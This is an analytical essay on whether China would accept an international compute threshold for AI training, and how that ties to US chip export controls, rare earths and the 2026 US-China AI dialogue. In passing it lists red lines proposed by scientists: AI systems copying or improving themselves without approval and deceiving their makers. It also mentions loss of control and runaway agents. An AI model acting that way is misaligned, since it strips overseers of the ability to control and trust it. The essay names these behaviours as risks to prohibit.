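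China has most to fear from a body that the United States controls. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes several institutions, including a partnership between the United States and its allies to develop frontier AI. The paper describes 10^26 FLOP as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny, with the threshold rising over time so that it affects only a few systems. Companies that refused the conditions couldn't get enough advanced chips for a frontier training run. Chinese companies already depend on US officials for chip licences, and they would have little reason to expect better treatment if the US government also had the main say over training, although such a system needn't discriminate against China.

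Plan A leaves the question largely open. In one of its scenes, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI models to keep learning after their release. Chinese regulators approve of it, American regulators want to ban it, and the dispute reaches the two presidents. They bargain and threaten until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that also applies to the United States. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this isn't a procedure, and doubts that any rule acceptable to one side would be acceptable to the other. Giving other countries a vote wouldn't solve the problem, because neither Washington nor Beijing would want them to have the deciding vote. One of Plan A's authors answered that case-by-case bargaining would still be better than the present situation, since each country would at least know what the other was doing.

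In that kind of bargaining, the outcome depends on what each government can threaten or offer at the time, and the United States can use its chip controls to do both. While the controls remain in place, China has reason to want a licensing threshold above its own largest training runs, so that it never has to bargain over those runs.

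## What has China said about limits on AI training?

No Chinese official or state body appears to have proposed or endorsed a number for an international compute threshold. The government's main statements on AI governance since 2023 contain no figure in FLOP and no call for countries to limit the size of training runs. China's own rules don't limit the size of training runs either. A company has to register a generative AI model with regulators before offering it to the public, but a lab can train a very large model and keep it in-house without registering it.

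Readers therefore have to infer China's attitude to a threshold from what officials have said about risk, chips and equal access, and from Chinese reactions when the head of an American AI company called for a slowdown. A speech by Xi Jinping is much better evidence of government policy than a newspaper editorial, and a scholar quoted in that newspaper may be giving only a personal view.

### Official texts: risk levels, but no FLOP

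The Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out China's general position in its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which calls on countries to test AI systems according to their level of risk and to manage them by tier and category. A compute threshold would be one way to define a tier, but the initiative doesn't define any tiers. It also says that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, and it opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

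That last phrase plainly covers the chip controls. IBTimes noted that Xi launched the initiative one day after Washington announced the tighter chip rules of October 2023. The initiative probably wasn't a reply to the new rules, since a day is too short to write a diplomatic text. But the original controls had been in force for a year by then.

It isn't clear how "equal rights to develop" AI would apply to a cap on training. The same cap for every country would be formally equal, but a Chinese negotiator could object that it is unfair to stop everyone when one country already has far more chips and better models. The principle counts more clearly against a licensing system in which American officials decide who may train.

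In later documents, officials mostly treat computing power as something the world needs more of. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which China presented at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, has a safety section that covers timely risk assessments and targeted responses. But the plan also covers building data centres and computing power faster, agreeing on common standards for computing power, and helping poorer countries develop their own AI, according to Digital Watch's translation, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang named the insufficient supply of AI chips as a bottleneck, according to *China proposes new global AI cooperation organisation*. He also wanted a global governance framework with broad consensus as soon as possible.

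The most technical official text is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national cybersecurity standards committee and China's computer emergency response centre released in September 2025. The framework grades risk by where a system is used, how widely it is used and how capable it is. Training compute is a common stand-in for capability, so Chinese regulators could add a FLOP figure to this scheme without redesigning it. They haven't done so yet, and the framework is non-binding guidance.

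On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed the agreement that created the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Li proposed in 2025 and which has its headquarters in Shanghai. The foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) gives the organisation's aims as international cooperation and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI, and mentions no power to limit or inspect training. Even if WAICO adopted a threshold, it wouldn't bind the United States, which has the largest training runs and isn't a member.

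A day later, China's main economic planning agency and other departments issued another plan for international cooperation. According to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), the plan's measures include better access to computing power, better data and more open-source development. China could keep asking for more computing power at conferences and still accept a limit on the largest training runs, since most uses of AI don't need them. But it would have to explain why the largest runs are different, and Chinese officials haven't yet tried to.

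### Xi Jinping on loss of control

The most authoritative statement on risk is Xi's speech at the 2026 World AI Conference. In *Full text*, Xi (2026) said that countries should set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI stays "always under human control", and should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a complaint that Fortune (2026) linked to US-led restrictions on technology for China.

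In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments by specialists on Chinese technology policy, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies pointed out that the speech was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. (In January he had raised it for future technologies in general.) She was cautious about what he meant, because "control" in Chinese AI policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A day earlier, an essay in the Communist Party's leading theory journal had given it a broad sense that includes preserving human judgment and power, which is quite different from the fear that a superintelligent system might escape its makers.

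Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a real change in Beijing's attitude and linked it to China's progress in AI. While Chinese models lagged, she wrote, decision-makers treated the safety of large general models as a distant problem and thought that regulating applications was enough. As the models approach the frontier, Beijing has become more willing to talk about their risks. In the previous section's model, catching up made a cap less attractive to China. If catching up also makes Chinese leaders more afraid of their own models, the two effects oppose each other, and nobody knows yet which is stronger.

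Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects the speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release. Such rules take effect after a model has been trained, whereas a compute threshold applies before training starts. The measures Xi listed, including monitoring, early warning and emergency response, also mostly deal with systems that already exist. The speech is good evidence that the leadership takes loss of control seriously enough to discuss it in public, but nothing in it suggests that Xi considers training runs above any particular size too dangerous to allow.

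### Chinese experts who accept thresholds

Some Chinese experts have gone further. In March 2024, a group of legal scholars, several of them from the China University of Political Science and Law, published a draft AI law with stricter duties for "critical" AI. That category includes foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build applications, once they reach a certain level of computing power, parameters or use, but the draft gives no numbers. The Model AI Law, another expert draft, by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would require a licence to develop or provide AI products and services on a "negative list", though it doesn't define the list by compute. Neither draft is government policy, but together they contain both parts of a licensing threshold, since the first uses computing power to help decide which models face stricter rules and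 the second requires licences.

The clearest support came the same month from scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. The signatories of their Beijing statement included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the internet company Baidu. They proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, and deceiving its makers. To prevent breaches, they recommended that governments immediately require registration of models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds.

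This is the closest thing to a Chinese endorsement of a compute threshold, though the threshold would only trigger reporting, and each country would run its own. Yao and Zhang later signed a far stronger statement, an October 2025 international appeal to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Both are eminent, and Beijing evidently tolerates their views but hasn't adopted them.

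Scholars closer to diplomacy ask for less. In an August 2026 *Foreign Policy* article, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, proposed an agenda for official US-Chinese talks. She sees the most promise in cooperation to prevent misuse by terrorists and criminals, for example through voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. She thinks the two governments could also move closer on testing before deployment, incident reporting and risk classification to address failures of the most advanced systems. She proposes emergency contact points between agencies as well, but doesn't propose a limit on training.

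One reason may be that such talks move slowly. Xiao's centre has held 14 rounds of unofficial dialogue with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019, and each side has published three reports on AI terminology, according to a June 2026 collection of essays from the centre. Experts who are still working out what the other side's terms mean are far from negotiating a numerical limit. After Xi and President Trump met in May 2026, Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance likewise judged the meeting by whether it helped the two sides understand each other's "bottom lines" and keep talking.

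Chinese companies have said the least about limits, and no major Chinese lab appears to have asked for a compute threshold. Xiao reports that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai, another leading Chinese lab, have recently spoken in public about artificial general intelligence and stressed safety evaluation and responsible deployment, but neither remark amounts to support for smaller training runs. Moonshot wants developers of open models to scale up their pre-training.

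### The Yuyuantantian conditions

The most specific terms for AI talks came from a social media account. On 30 August 2026, while the two governments were preparing for a dialogue on AI, the account Yuyuantantian published a post with the title "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports the main conditions:

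- Before any "substantive" discussion, the United States must prove that its AI companies are subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits.
- The talks must distinguish genuine security threats from mere technological competition.
- All participants must draw that line together.

Much of the post attacks Anthropic. Yuyuantantian (2026) opens with the company's commercial success and its claims to be helping humanity, then turns to public hostility in the United States and a Chinese ministry's warning that Anthropic's programming tool could send users' data abroad without their consent. It uses these points to argue that American companies can't be trusted to define safety for everyone. It says the "control" that Washington proposes would make China accept an order that American companies had partly written.

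Yuyuantantian is affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, and Bloomberg describes it as an account that often signals official policy thinking. Its post is therefore more significant than ordinary commentary, but it isn't a government position. Xiao wrote a day later that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda or specific objectives for the dialogue. On 9 September, the commerce ministry offered "constructive and professional discussions" on the basis of equality and mutual benefit, without asking the United States to audit its companies first. The post may have been a way to test reactions, or an opening bid that officials could easily drop.

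If officials did hold to these terms, a compute threshold could satisfy them. An agreement that applied the same limit and inspections to both countries would put American companies under the rules called for in the post. The condition about drawing the line together would be harder to meet, because it would rule out simply adopting an American figure, such as the 10^26 FLOP in the 2023 executive order. It would favour a threshold that both governments set and revise. The conditions Bloomberg reports don't mention chips, although the post describes American policy as an effort to contain China's technological rise.

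### Reactions to Amodei's essay

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI developers to slow down and the US government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. The essay gave speakers from China a concrete proposal to respond to.

ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. He didn't say whether slowing AI development was a good idea. The same report mentions that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, so the government does see some risk in AI, despite Guo's complaint about fearmongering.

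China's commerce ministry probably didn't respond to Amodei's essay. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ministry called the essay further proof of an American pursuit of technological hegemony. But almost the same words appear in a statement the ministry made on 9 September, three days before Amodei published the essay. That statement, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), responded to three American security agencies that had accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

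The ministry's statement is still useful evidence because it repeatedly mentions computing power. In it, the ministry accuses Washington of seeking a monopoly on computing power and says everyone should have open and fair access to AI resources. It also threatens countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese AI companies on the pretext of stopping distillation. Six weeks later, the ministry objected to American sanctions on such companies, according to the headline of Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

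The state-run newspaper Global Times was blunter about Amodei. Its editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. Its news report, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), quotes three Chinese experts who made different points.

Xiang Ligang, a telecoms and technology commentator, called the essay hostile, groundless and contradictory. Xiang said Amodei accepts that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and models to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian gave a commercial explanation, saying that cheap and open Chinese models threaten Anthropic's business and that further restrictions would protect it.

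Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on embodied AI (robots and other physical systems) at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, was suspicious of the warnings. He said technology companies have strong short-term incentives to make AI look more powerful and dangerous than it is. In his view, once people believe that AI will decide the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" and its valuation rises. He added that long-term risks should be taken seriously.

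This sample may not be representative, because Global Times chose the experts and quotations and wanted to show American hypocrisy. In her own article two weeks earlier, Xiao had written mostly about what the two countries could do together.

### Limits as such, or limits with chip controls?

The hostile reaction to Amodei could mean that China rejects limits on AI development in general, or only those proposed by people who want to deny it chips. Comparing reactions to several proposals can help distinguish these explanations, since only some of the proposals combine limits on AI development with restrictions on China's access to chips.

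| Proposal or measure | Limits AI development for everyone? | Restricts China's access? | Chinese reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement on red lines, March 2024 | Yes | No | Prominent scientists signed it |
| Anthropic's policy paper, May 2026 | No | Yes | A state newspaper attacked it |
| US advisory on distillation, September 2026 | No | Yes, to American models | The commerce ministry condemned it |
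| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | The foreign ministry and state media criticised it |

Anthropic's paper of May 2026 was about how the United States could stay ahead of China. In a state newspaper article, *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, Liang and Hu (2026) complained that the company had advised Washington to slow China down when it should have advocated dialogue. Four months later, Chinese commentators said much the same about Amodei's essay, although he now wanted American companies to slow down as well. Adding a general slowdown to the restrictions doesn't seem to have changed the reaction much, which suggests that Chinese commentators objected to the restrictions themselves.

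The comparison is weak in one important respect, because the only proposal for limits without restrictions on China drew support from scientists, not officials. Washington has never offered Beijing a compute threshold together with an end to the chip controls, so Beijing has given no official answer to such an offer.

Some evidence also suggests that China dislikes limits in themselves. Liu suspects that companies exaggerate the dangers, and that objection would apply to any threshold, whatever happened to US chip controls. Global Times reinforced it by quoting Western sceptics who regard warnings about AI as marketing. The Chinese government has also not proposed a limit, despite several good opportunities. By the reasoning of the previous section, a cap near China's own largest training run would hold back only the Americans. Xi could have suggested one in Shanghai in July 2026 and presented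 it as a contribution to world safety, but he instead offered developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars.

This silence conflicts with the view of some American hawks that China badly wants limits. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank, argues that Beijing strongly prefers arms control for AI because it is behind in important areas and intends to cheat while the United States obeys. China's being behind fits the model in the previous section, but a government that badly wanted a limit on training would presumably have asked for one by now.

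China may have tactical reasons to stay silent. A Chinese proposal with a number in it would give other governments a clue about the largest training run China can carry out, and it would later tie Chinese developers to that number. Or the government may care more about access than about limits. Bloomberg reports that Chinese officials worry that the United States could use Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, as a weapon against China. Stopping American companies from training such models would be one remedy, but according to people familiar with the discussions, the officials asked why Anthropic wouldn't let China use Mythos.

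Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written by someone who has taken part in some unofficial talks, reports that Chinese participants there often argue that if the United States is really worried about frontier AI, it should first regulate its own companies and stop racing ahead at full speed. Yuyuantantian made a similar demand three months later, so its post probably reflected a view that was already common among Chinese experts. Some Chinese observers also think that Washington seeks guardrails when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large.

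According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese analysts find it hard to believe that safety proposals are about mutual security while Washington treats AI as a zero-sum contest and keeps tightening chip controls. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted by ABC News, says Beijing's question is what cooperation would look like if the United States wants to work together on safety while restricting China's access to computing power.

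On balance, there is much better evidence that China objects to limits combined with chip controls than that it objects to limits as such. But ending the controls wouldn't remove every obstacle, and Geopolitechs lists several others. Chinese analysts doubt that an American promise would survive Congress or the next president. Some think that a deal between only the US and China would undercut China's support for the United Nations and its claim to speak for developing countries. Some also fear that joint safety tests would enable espionage, because a thorough test requires access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), code and data. They would probably consider such access unacceptable.

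A simple compute threshold might ease these Chinese experts' fears about inspection better than joint testing would, because inspectors can estimate the size of a training run from the chips and time it used, without seeing the model's weights or data. The MIRI draft would still involve the kind of inspection they fear, because it includes access to training code and data.

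## Has China made relief from the chip controls a condition of agreement?

No official Chinese text appears to make relief from the chip controls a condition for an agreement on AI safety. China has often pressed for relief, but mostly in trade talks, where it had rare earths to offer or withhold. In September 2026, with the controls still in force, China agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither government announced any new access to chips in return.

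This is only weak evidence about a compute threshold, because China gives up very little by talking and could give up a great deal by accepting a cap on training. Beijing has never had to say what it would want in return for such a cap.

Chinese officials have raised the controls in AI talks at least once. The two governments met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and China's foreign ministry said afterwards that its delegation had taken a stern position on American restrictions. No second round followed. But in November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the chip controls didn't stop China from accepting a specific limit on AI. (It was an easy one to accept, since neither country was planning to hand that decision to a machine.)

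The table lists the main episodes since then and the kind of evidence for each.

| Episode | What China asked for or threatened | Setting | Evidence | Relief from US controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, June 2025 | Slow licences for rare earths | Trade talks | Named US officials | Chip-design software, then the H20 |
| August 2025 | Easier access to HBM | Trade talks | Unnamed sources | None |
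| Busan, October 2025 | Much wider rare-earth controls | Trade talks | Official texts from both sides | A rule on subsidiaries suspended for a year |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No chip demand among the reported outcomes | Summit | Official text and press reports | None announced |
| Washington, September 2026 | No chip demand among the reported outcomes | Trade talks, AI dialogue and summit | Official texts from both sides | None announced |
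| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Countermeasures against the remote-access rule | Public statements before the summit | Named spokesman and a ministry | None announced |

### What rare earths bought in 2025

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Small amounts of two of them, dysprosium and terbium, keep the magnets in electric motors and missiles strong at high temperatures. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths and makes a similar share of the strongest magnets. In April 2025, after the United States raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. Officials issued the licences slowly, and Ford soon had to stop production at a Chicago plant for lack of magnets.

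In May, the US government told the main suppliers of chip-design software to stop selling to China. The two sides met in London in June, China promised to speed up its licences, and by early July the software was on sale again. Less than two weeks later, the United States promised to allow H20 sales. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the administration had included the H20 in its deal over magnets. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, also said the United States had used the chip in the negotiations. Both had an interest in presenting a reversal as a bargain, but the timing supports their account.

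In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington that they wanted the US to ease its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as part of a trade deal before a summit between Trump and Xi. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, so this is weaker evidence than an official demand. The report is plausible, though, because HBM is the tightest constraint on Huawei's production. The US did not ease those controls.

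A sharper confrontation followed in the autumn. On 29 September, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its Entity List restrictions to any business at least half owned by listed companies. Ten days later, China announced rare-earth controls that closely resembled the American controls in form. They covered even foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1% of their value. China would review applications case by case if the materials were for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips with 256 layers or more.

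Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese commitments to "effectively eliminate" current and proposed controls on rare earths and to end retaliation against American chipmakers. China's commerce ministry described a narrower exchange, in which China would suspend the October measures and the United States would suspend its rule on subsidiaries, both for a year. The ministry did not promise to abolish the licences it had introduced in April.

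Later events fit the Chinese version better. More than a year after Busan, rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official quoted there, said China had learned to carry out its promises step by step instead of all at once. Releasing shipments gradually lets China keep threatening to stop them.

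China used rare earths as leverage to get relief from American export controls, including one on an AI chip. It made no commitment on AI in return, and Washington doesn't seem to have asked for one. If China can get chips in exchange for rare-earth magnets, it has less reason to accept a compute threshold on its own training runs to get them.

China's leverage from rare earths weakens with use, however, because each threat makes alternative suppliers easier to finance. In July 2025, the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. New mines and magnet plants take years to build, so China's position is probably safe for a while.

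### The same negotiators for trade and AI

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) listed a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" first among the outcomes. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists four results of the Beijing and Washington meetings, none of them relief from the chip controls: new bodies for trade and investment, a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods, better communication about AI risks, and an extension of the truce to 10 January 2027.

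Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group, quoted by AsiaOne, counts an easing of the technology embargo among China's gains. Wang presumably means the sale of older Nvidia chips, but Trump had announced the decision on H200 sales five months before the Beijing summit.

Talks on AI began within the trade negotiations. On 20 September 2026, Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative in New York, and the two teams discussed AI as well as trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). He Yadong, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry, later called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' mechanism for economic and trade consultations. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), he said the trade agenda included tariff cuts, the two new bodies and the extension of the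 truce. He Yadong did not mention chip controls.

That arrangement makes it easy to link the two subjects without writing anything down. Bessent negotiates over tariffs and leads the American side in the AI talks, and his department helped write the remote-access rule. He Lifeng could tell him in a single meeting that progress on AI risk depended on access to HBM, and the public record would show only a trade complaint and a slow AI dialogue.

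Xi did not make relief from the chip controls a condition of agreement in public. Speaking at the White House on 24 September, he said that both countries had the ability and responsibility to manage AI for good and keep it under human control. Xinhua's *Xi's remarks at arrival ceremony at the White House* (2026) also reports his hope that Chinese companies will be "treated fairly" in the United States. The two remarks are only a few sentences apart, but he did not make one depend on the other.

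### What the AI dialogue and the incident channel require

The US and Chinese governments published almost identical sentences about AI after the Washington summit. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The governments said they had set up a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents.

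The American and Chinese texts differ in two small ways. The American text promises the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese text "in November 2026". The American text also calls the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese text calls it AI throughout. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Since the governments differ even on how they present the name, it would be unwise to rely on one side's summary of anything more complicated.

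Neither sentence mentions training compute, chips or a threshold. The dialogue obliges the two governments to meet and talk, and the channel obliges them to set up a means of contact. Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what the governments would have to tell each other. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before every test of a long-range ballistic missile, and to give the launch site and the area where the missile would land. The AI channel has no published rule of this kind, so a government could train a model of any size without telling the other and still be within the terms.

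Reports of the talks have also mentioned "minimum guardrails". Neither government uses the phrase in its sentences on AI, and neither appears to have published a list of such guardrails, so for now they don't commit either government to anything. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

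The plans for the November session were somewhat more specific. Bessent had said in September that the aim was a common understanding of major risks such as runaway AI agents, according to the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily. In late September, the account Yuyuantantian, which had set out conditions for AI talks a month earlier, described three practical directions for November:

- The two sides would discuss how to classify and grade AI risks, starting with what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control.
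- They would settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if one side failed to report.
- They would place AI governance in a wider framework, with a full role for China and a voice for more countries.

Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reprinted the post. The post cites an unnamed person involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that time had been short in September and that the governments planned to take up specific issues in November. The issues it lists do not include chip controls or limits on training. This is only one social media post, but the account would have been an obvious place for Beijing to signal that chips came first, if it had wanted to.

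The talks seem to be heading towards tests of finished models rather than a compute threshold. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A system for grading risks could still eventually include a compute threshold.

### Did the November dialogue take place?

Neither government appears to have published an account of a separate AI session in November. Bessent planned to travel to Shenzhen for the summit and had said the meeting there would advance the new dialogue. The Chinese news site ifeng also reported, in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), that "super intelligence" would be a focus of the American side's talks in Shenzhen. After meeting Xi on 19 November, Trump told reporters they had discussed AI, trade and oil shipments.

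The next dialogue may not have taken place by 24 November. An opinion article by Gilad Abiri, published that day in the Chinese magazine Caixin, had a caption that still described the dialogue as set for November. Abiri argued that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system.

The officials may have talked privately in Shenzhen and chosen to say little about it, or the session may have been delayed until December, when Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami. A delay could mean that Beijing was holding back the AI talks because of the new chip rule, but it could also have happened because the American government was busy with a lost midterm election and the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive.

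China has suspended talks over unrelated disputes before. It broke off climate talks with the United States in 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and suspended nuclear arms control talks in 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Both times it announced the decision and gave the reason. It made no such announcement about the AI dialogue in November 2026, which suggests that it had not formally made the dialogue depend on chips.

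### The response to the remote-access rule

The remote-access rule was quite a good test of this, because Washington filed it three days before the Shenzhen summit and it took effect on the day of the meeting. The rule threatened a large part of China's computing power, so if relief from the controls were a strict condition for cooperating on AI, it should have done visible damage.

China protested immediately. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two countries' common understandings, according to ChinaTechNews' *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). He said China would take necessary measures. The commerce ministry firmly opposed the rule, urged Washington to settle differences through consultation, and warned of countermeasures.

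Xi then went to the airport to greet Trump, which he had never done for a foreign leader. China's official account of their meeting didn't mention chip controls, rare earths or the trade truce. It did include a demand that the United States "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan, so Beijing was willing to put grievances in the text when it considered them important enough.

In 2025, China answered the rule on subsidiaries within ten days by threatening the world's supply of rare earths, but it met the remote-access rule only with statements. One reason may be that the rule on subsidiaries affected a huge number of Chinese businesses, whereas remote access matters mainly to AI companies. The truce also gives China substantial benefits, including the suspension of some American measures, and retaliation would put them at risk.

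Beijing may be waiting to ask for relief. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, nine days before public comments on the remote-access rule close and about five weeks before existing data centres need licences. The Miami summit comes before all of these dates. China can therefore ask for changes to the rule while the two governments negotiate over extending the truce, and it still has leverage in the rare-earth shipments it has been holding back. Any such demand would again be part of trade talks.

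### Why turn down chips that Washington will sell?

Beijing's treatment of Nvidia is the best evidence that access to American chips isn't China's main demand. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China's internet regulator publicly summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Press reports citing unnamed sources then said that officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, and in September had told large technology firms to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. In November 2025, Reuters, also citing unnamed sources, reported that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese AI chips.

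Beijing treated the H200 similarly in 2026, letting in only a small part of the supply waiting in Hong Kong. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, had concluded in December 2025 that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors.

Protecting Huawei from competition is only a partial explanation, because Huawei can't meet existing demand and would lose few sales this year if China let in 600,000 H200s. The greater worry is probably software, since Huawei needs programmers to get used to its system instead of Nvidia's. Lutnick added to this worry in July 2025 by saying that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. According to the Financial Times, some Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting, and the government then discouraged H20 purchases.

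Refusing the chips could also be a bargaining tactic. If China appears desperate for the H200, it has little hope of being offered Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips or HBM, and it can easily lift its import restrictions once the US makes a better offer. The partial approvals fit this explanation. But Chinese developers could have been training models on the chips in the meantime, and a government that cared mainly about matching the largest American training runs would be very reluctant to wait.

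Washington didn't ask for anything on AI safety in exchange for the H200 either. It asked for 25% of the money.

### Chips, memory or an end to the restrictions?

Chinese AI companies want chips, as their purchases and rentals show. A Huawei factory that might be competitive in 2029 is little help to a company that has to release its next model within months.

The government's choices suggest that it wants HBM and chipmaking tools more than finished chips. Suppose Beijing could either admit the 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong or buy enough foreign HBM for Huawei to supply the same computing power. Huawei's 950 chips each provide about 0.5 H100-equivalents, so the company would need to make 1.2 million more of them. If 10 million stacks of HBM are enough for one to two million Ascend chips, this would take roughly 6 to 12 million stacks, and SMIC would have to supply the logic dies. Buying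 HBM would be slower than admitting the H200s, and the resulting chips would be harder to use. But the money would go to Chinese firms, their engineers would gain experience, and programmers would have to learn Huawei's software. A government that mainly wants independence would therefore choose the HBM, and the request reported in August 2025 is consistent with that preference.

Chipmaking tools would serve that aim even better, because they would help China make both logic chips and its own HBM. There is less direct evidence that China has asked for the tools. Its negotiators may assume that Washington would refuse.

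In official statements, China objects mostly to the restrictions themselves, which it describes as economic coercion, an abuse of national security, and the application of American rules in other countries. Some of this is standard diplomatic language, but the complaint has substance. Even when Washington allows H200 sales, American officials decide how many chips China may have and can change their minds, so more licences don't resolve China's objection to depending on American permission.

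These aims call for different concessions. More licences for Nvidia chips would please the companies, and a promise to stop adding restrictions might satisfy the diplomats, but neither would help Huawei much. Beijing seems to value access to memory and chipmaking tools most. Washington has most reason to refuse that concession, because even Americans who favour selling chips to China want to limit Huawei's growth.

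## How could chip access be exchanged for a threshold?

Neither the US nor the Chinese government appears to have offered to trade chips for a limit on training, so the ideas for such an exchange come mostly from American analysts and executives. Some of them reject any exchange and would keep or tighten the controls whatever China agrees to. Others would use the controls as a threat, sell China a limited number of chips, or ease the controls early to build trust.

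If the two governments wanted to exchange chip access for a threshold, they would probably have to do it in stages, because a chip keeps working for years after delivery, while either country could abandon the threshold overnight. Inspectors would also have to count the chips China makes itself, which is much harder than tracking exported ones.

### Keep the controls and slow down anyway

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps. First, each frontier AI company would give outside evaluators the same access its employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". Amodei says that pacing doesn't mean halting training, so this isn't a proposal for a cap. Governments could still use a compute threshold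 to put pacing into practice.

The chip controls affect how much slowing the plan allows. As *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises Amodei's argument, democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. If the lead is seven or eight months, American companies can delay by about that long, and tighter controls might allow a longer delay. Amodei's November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), again combines safety coordination with China and "holding the line on export controls".

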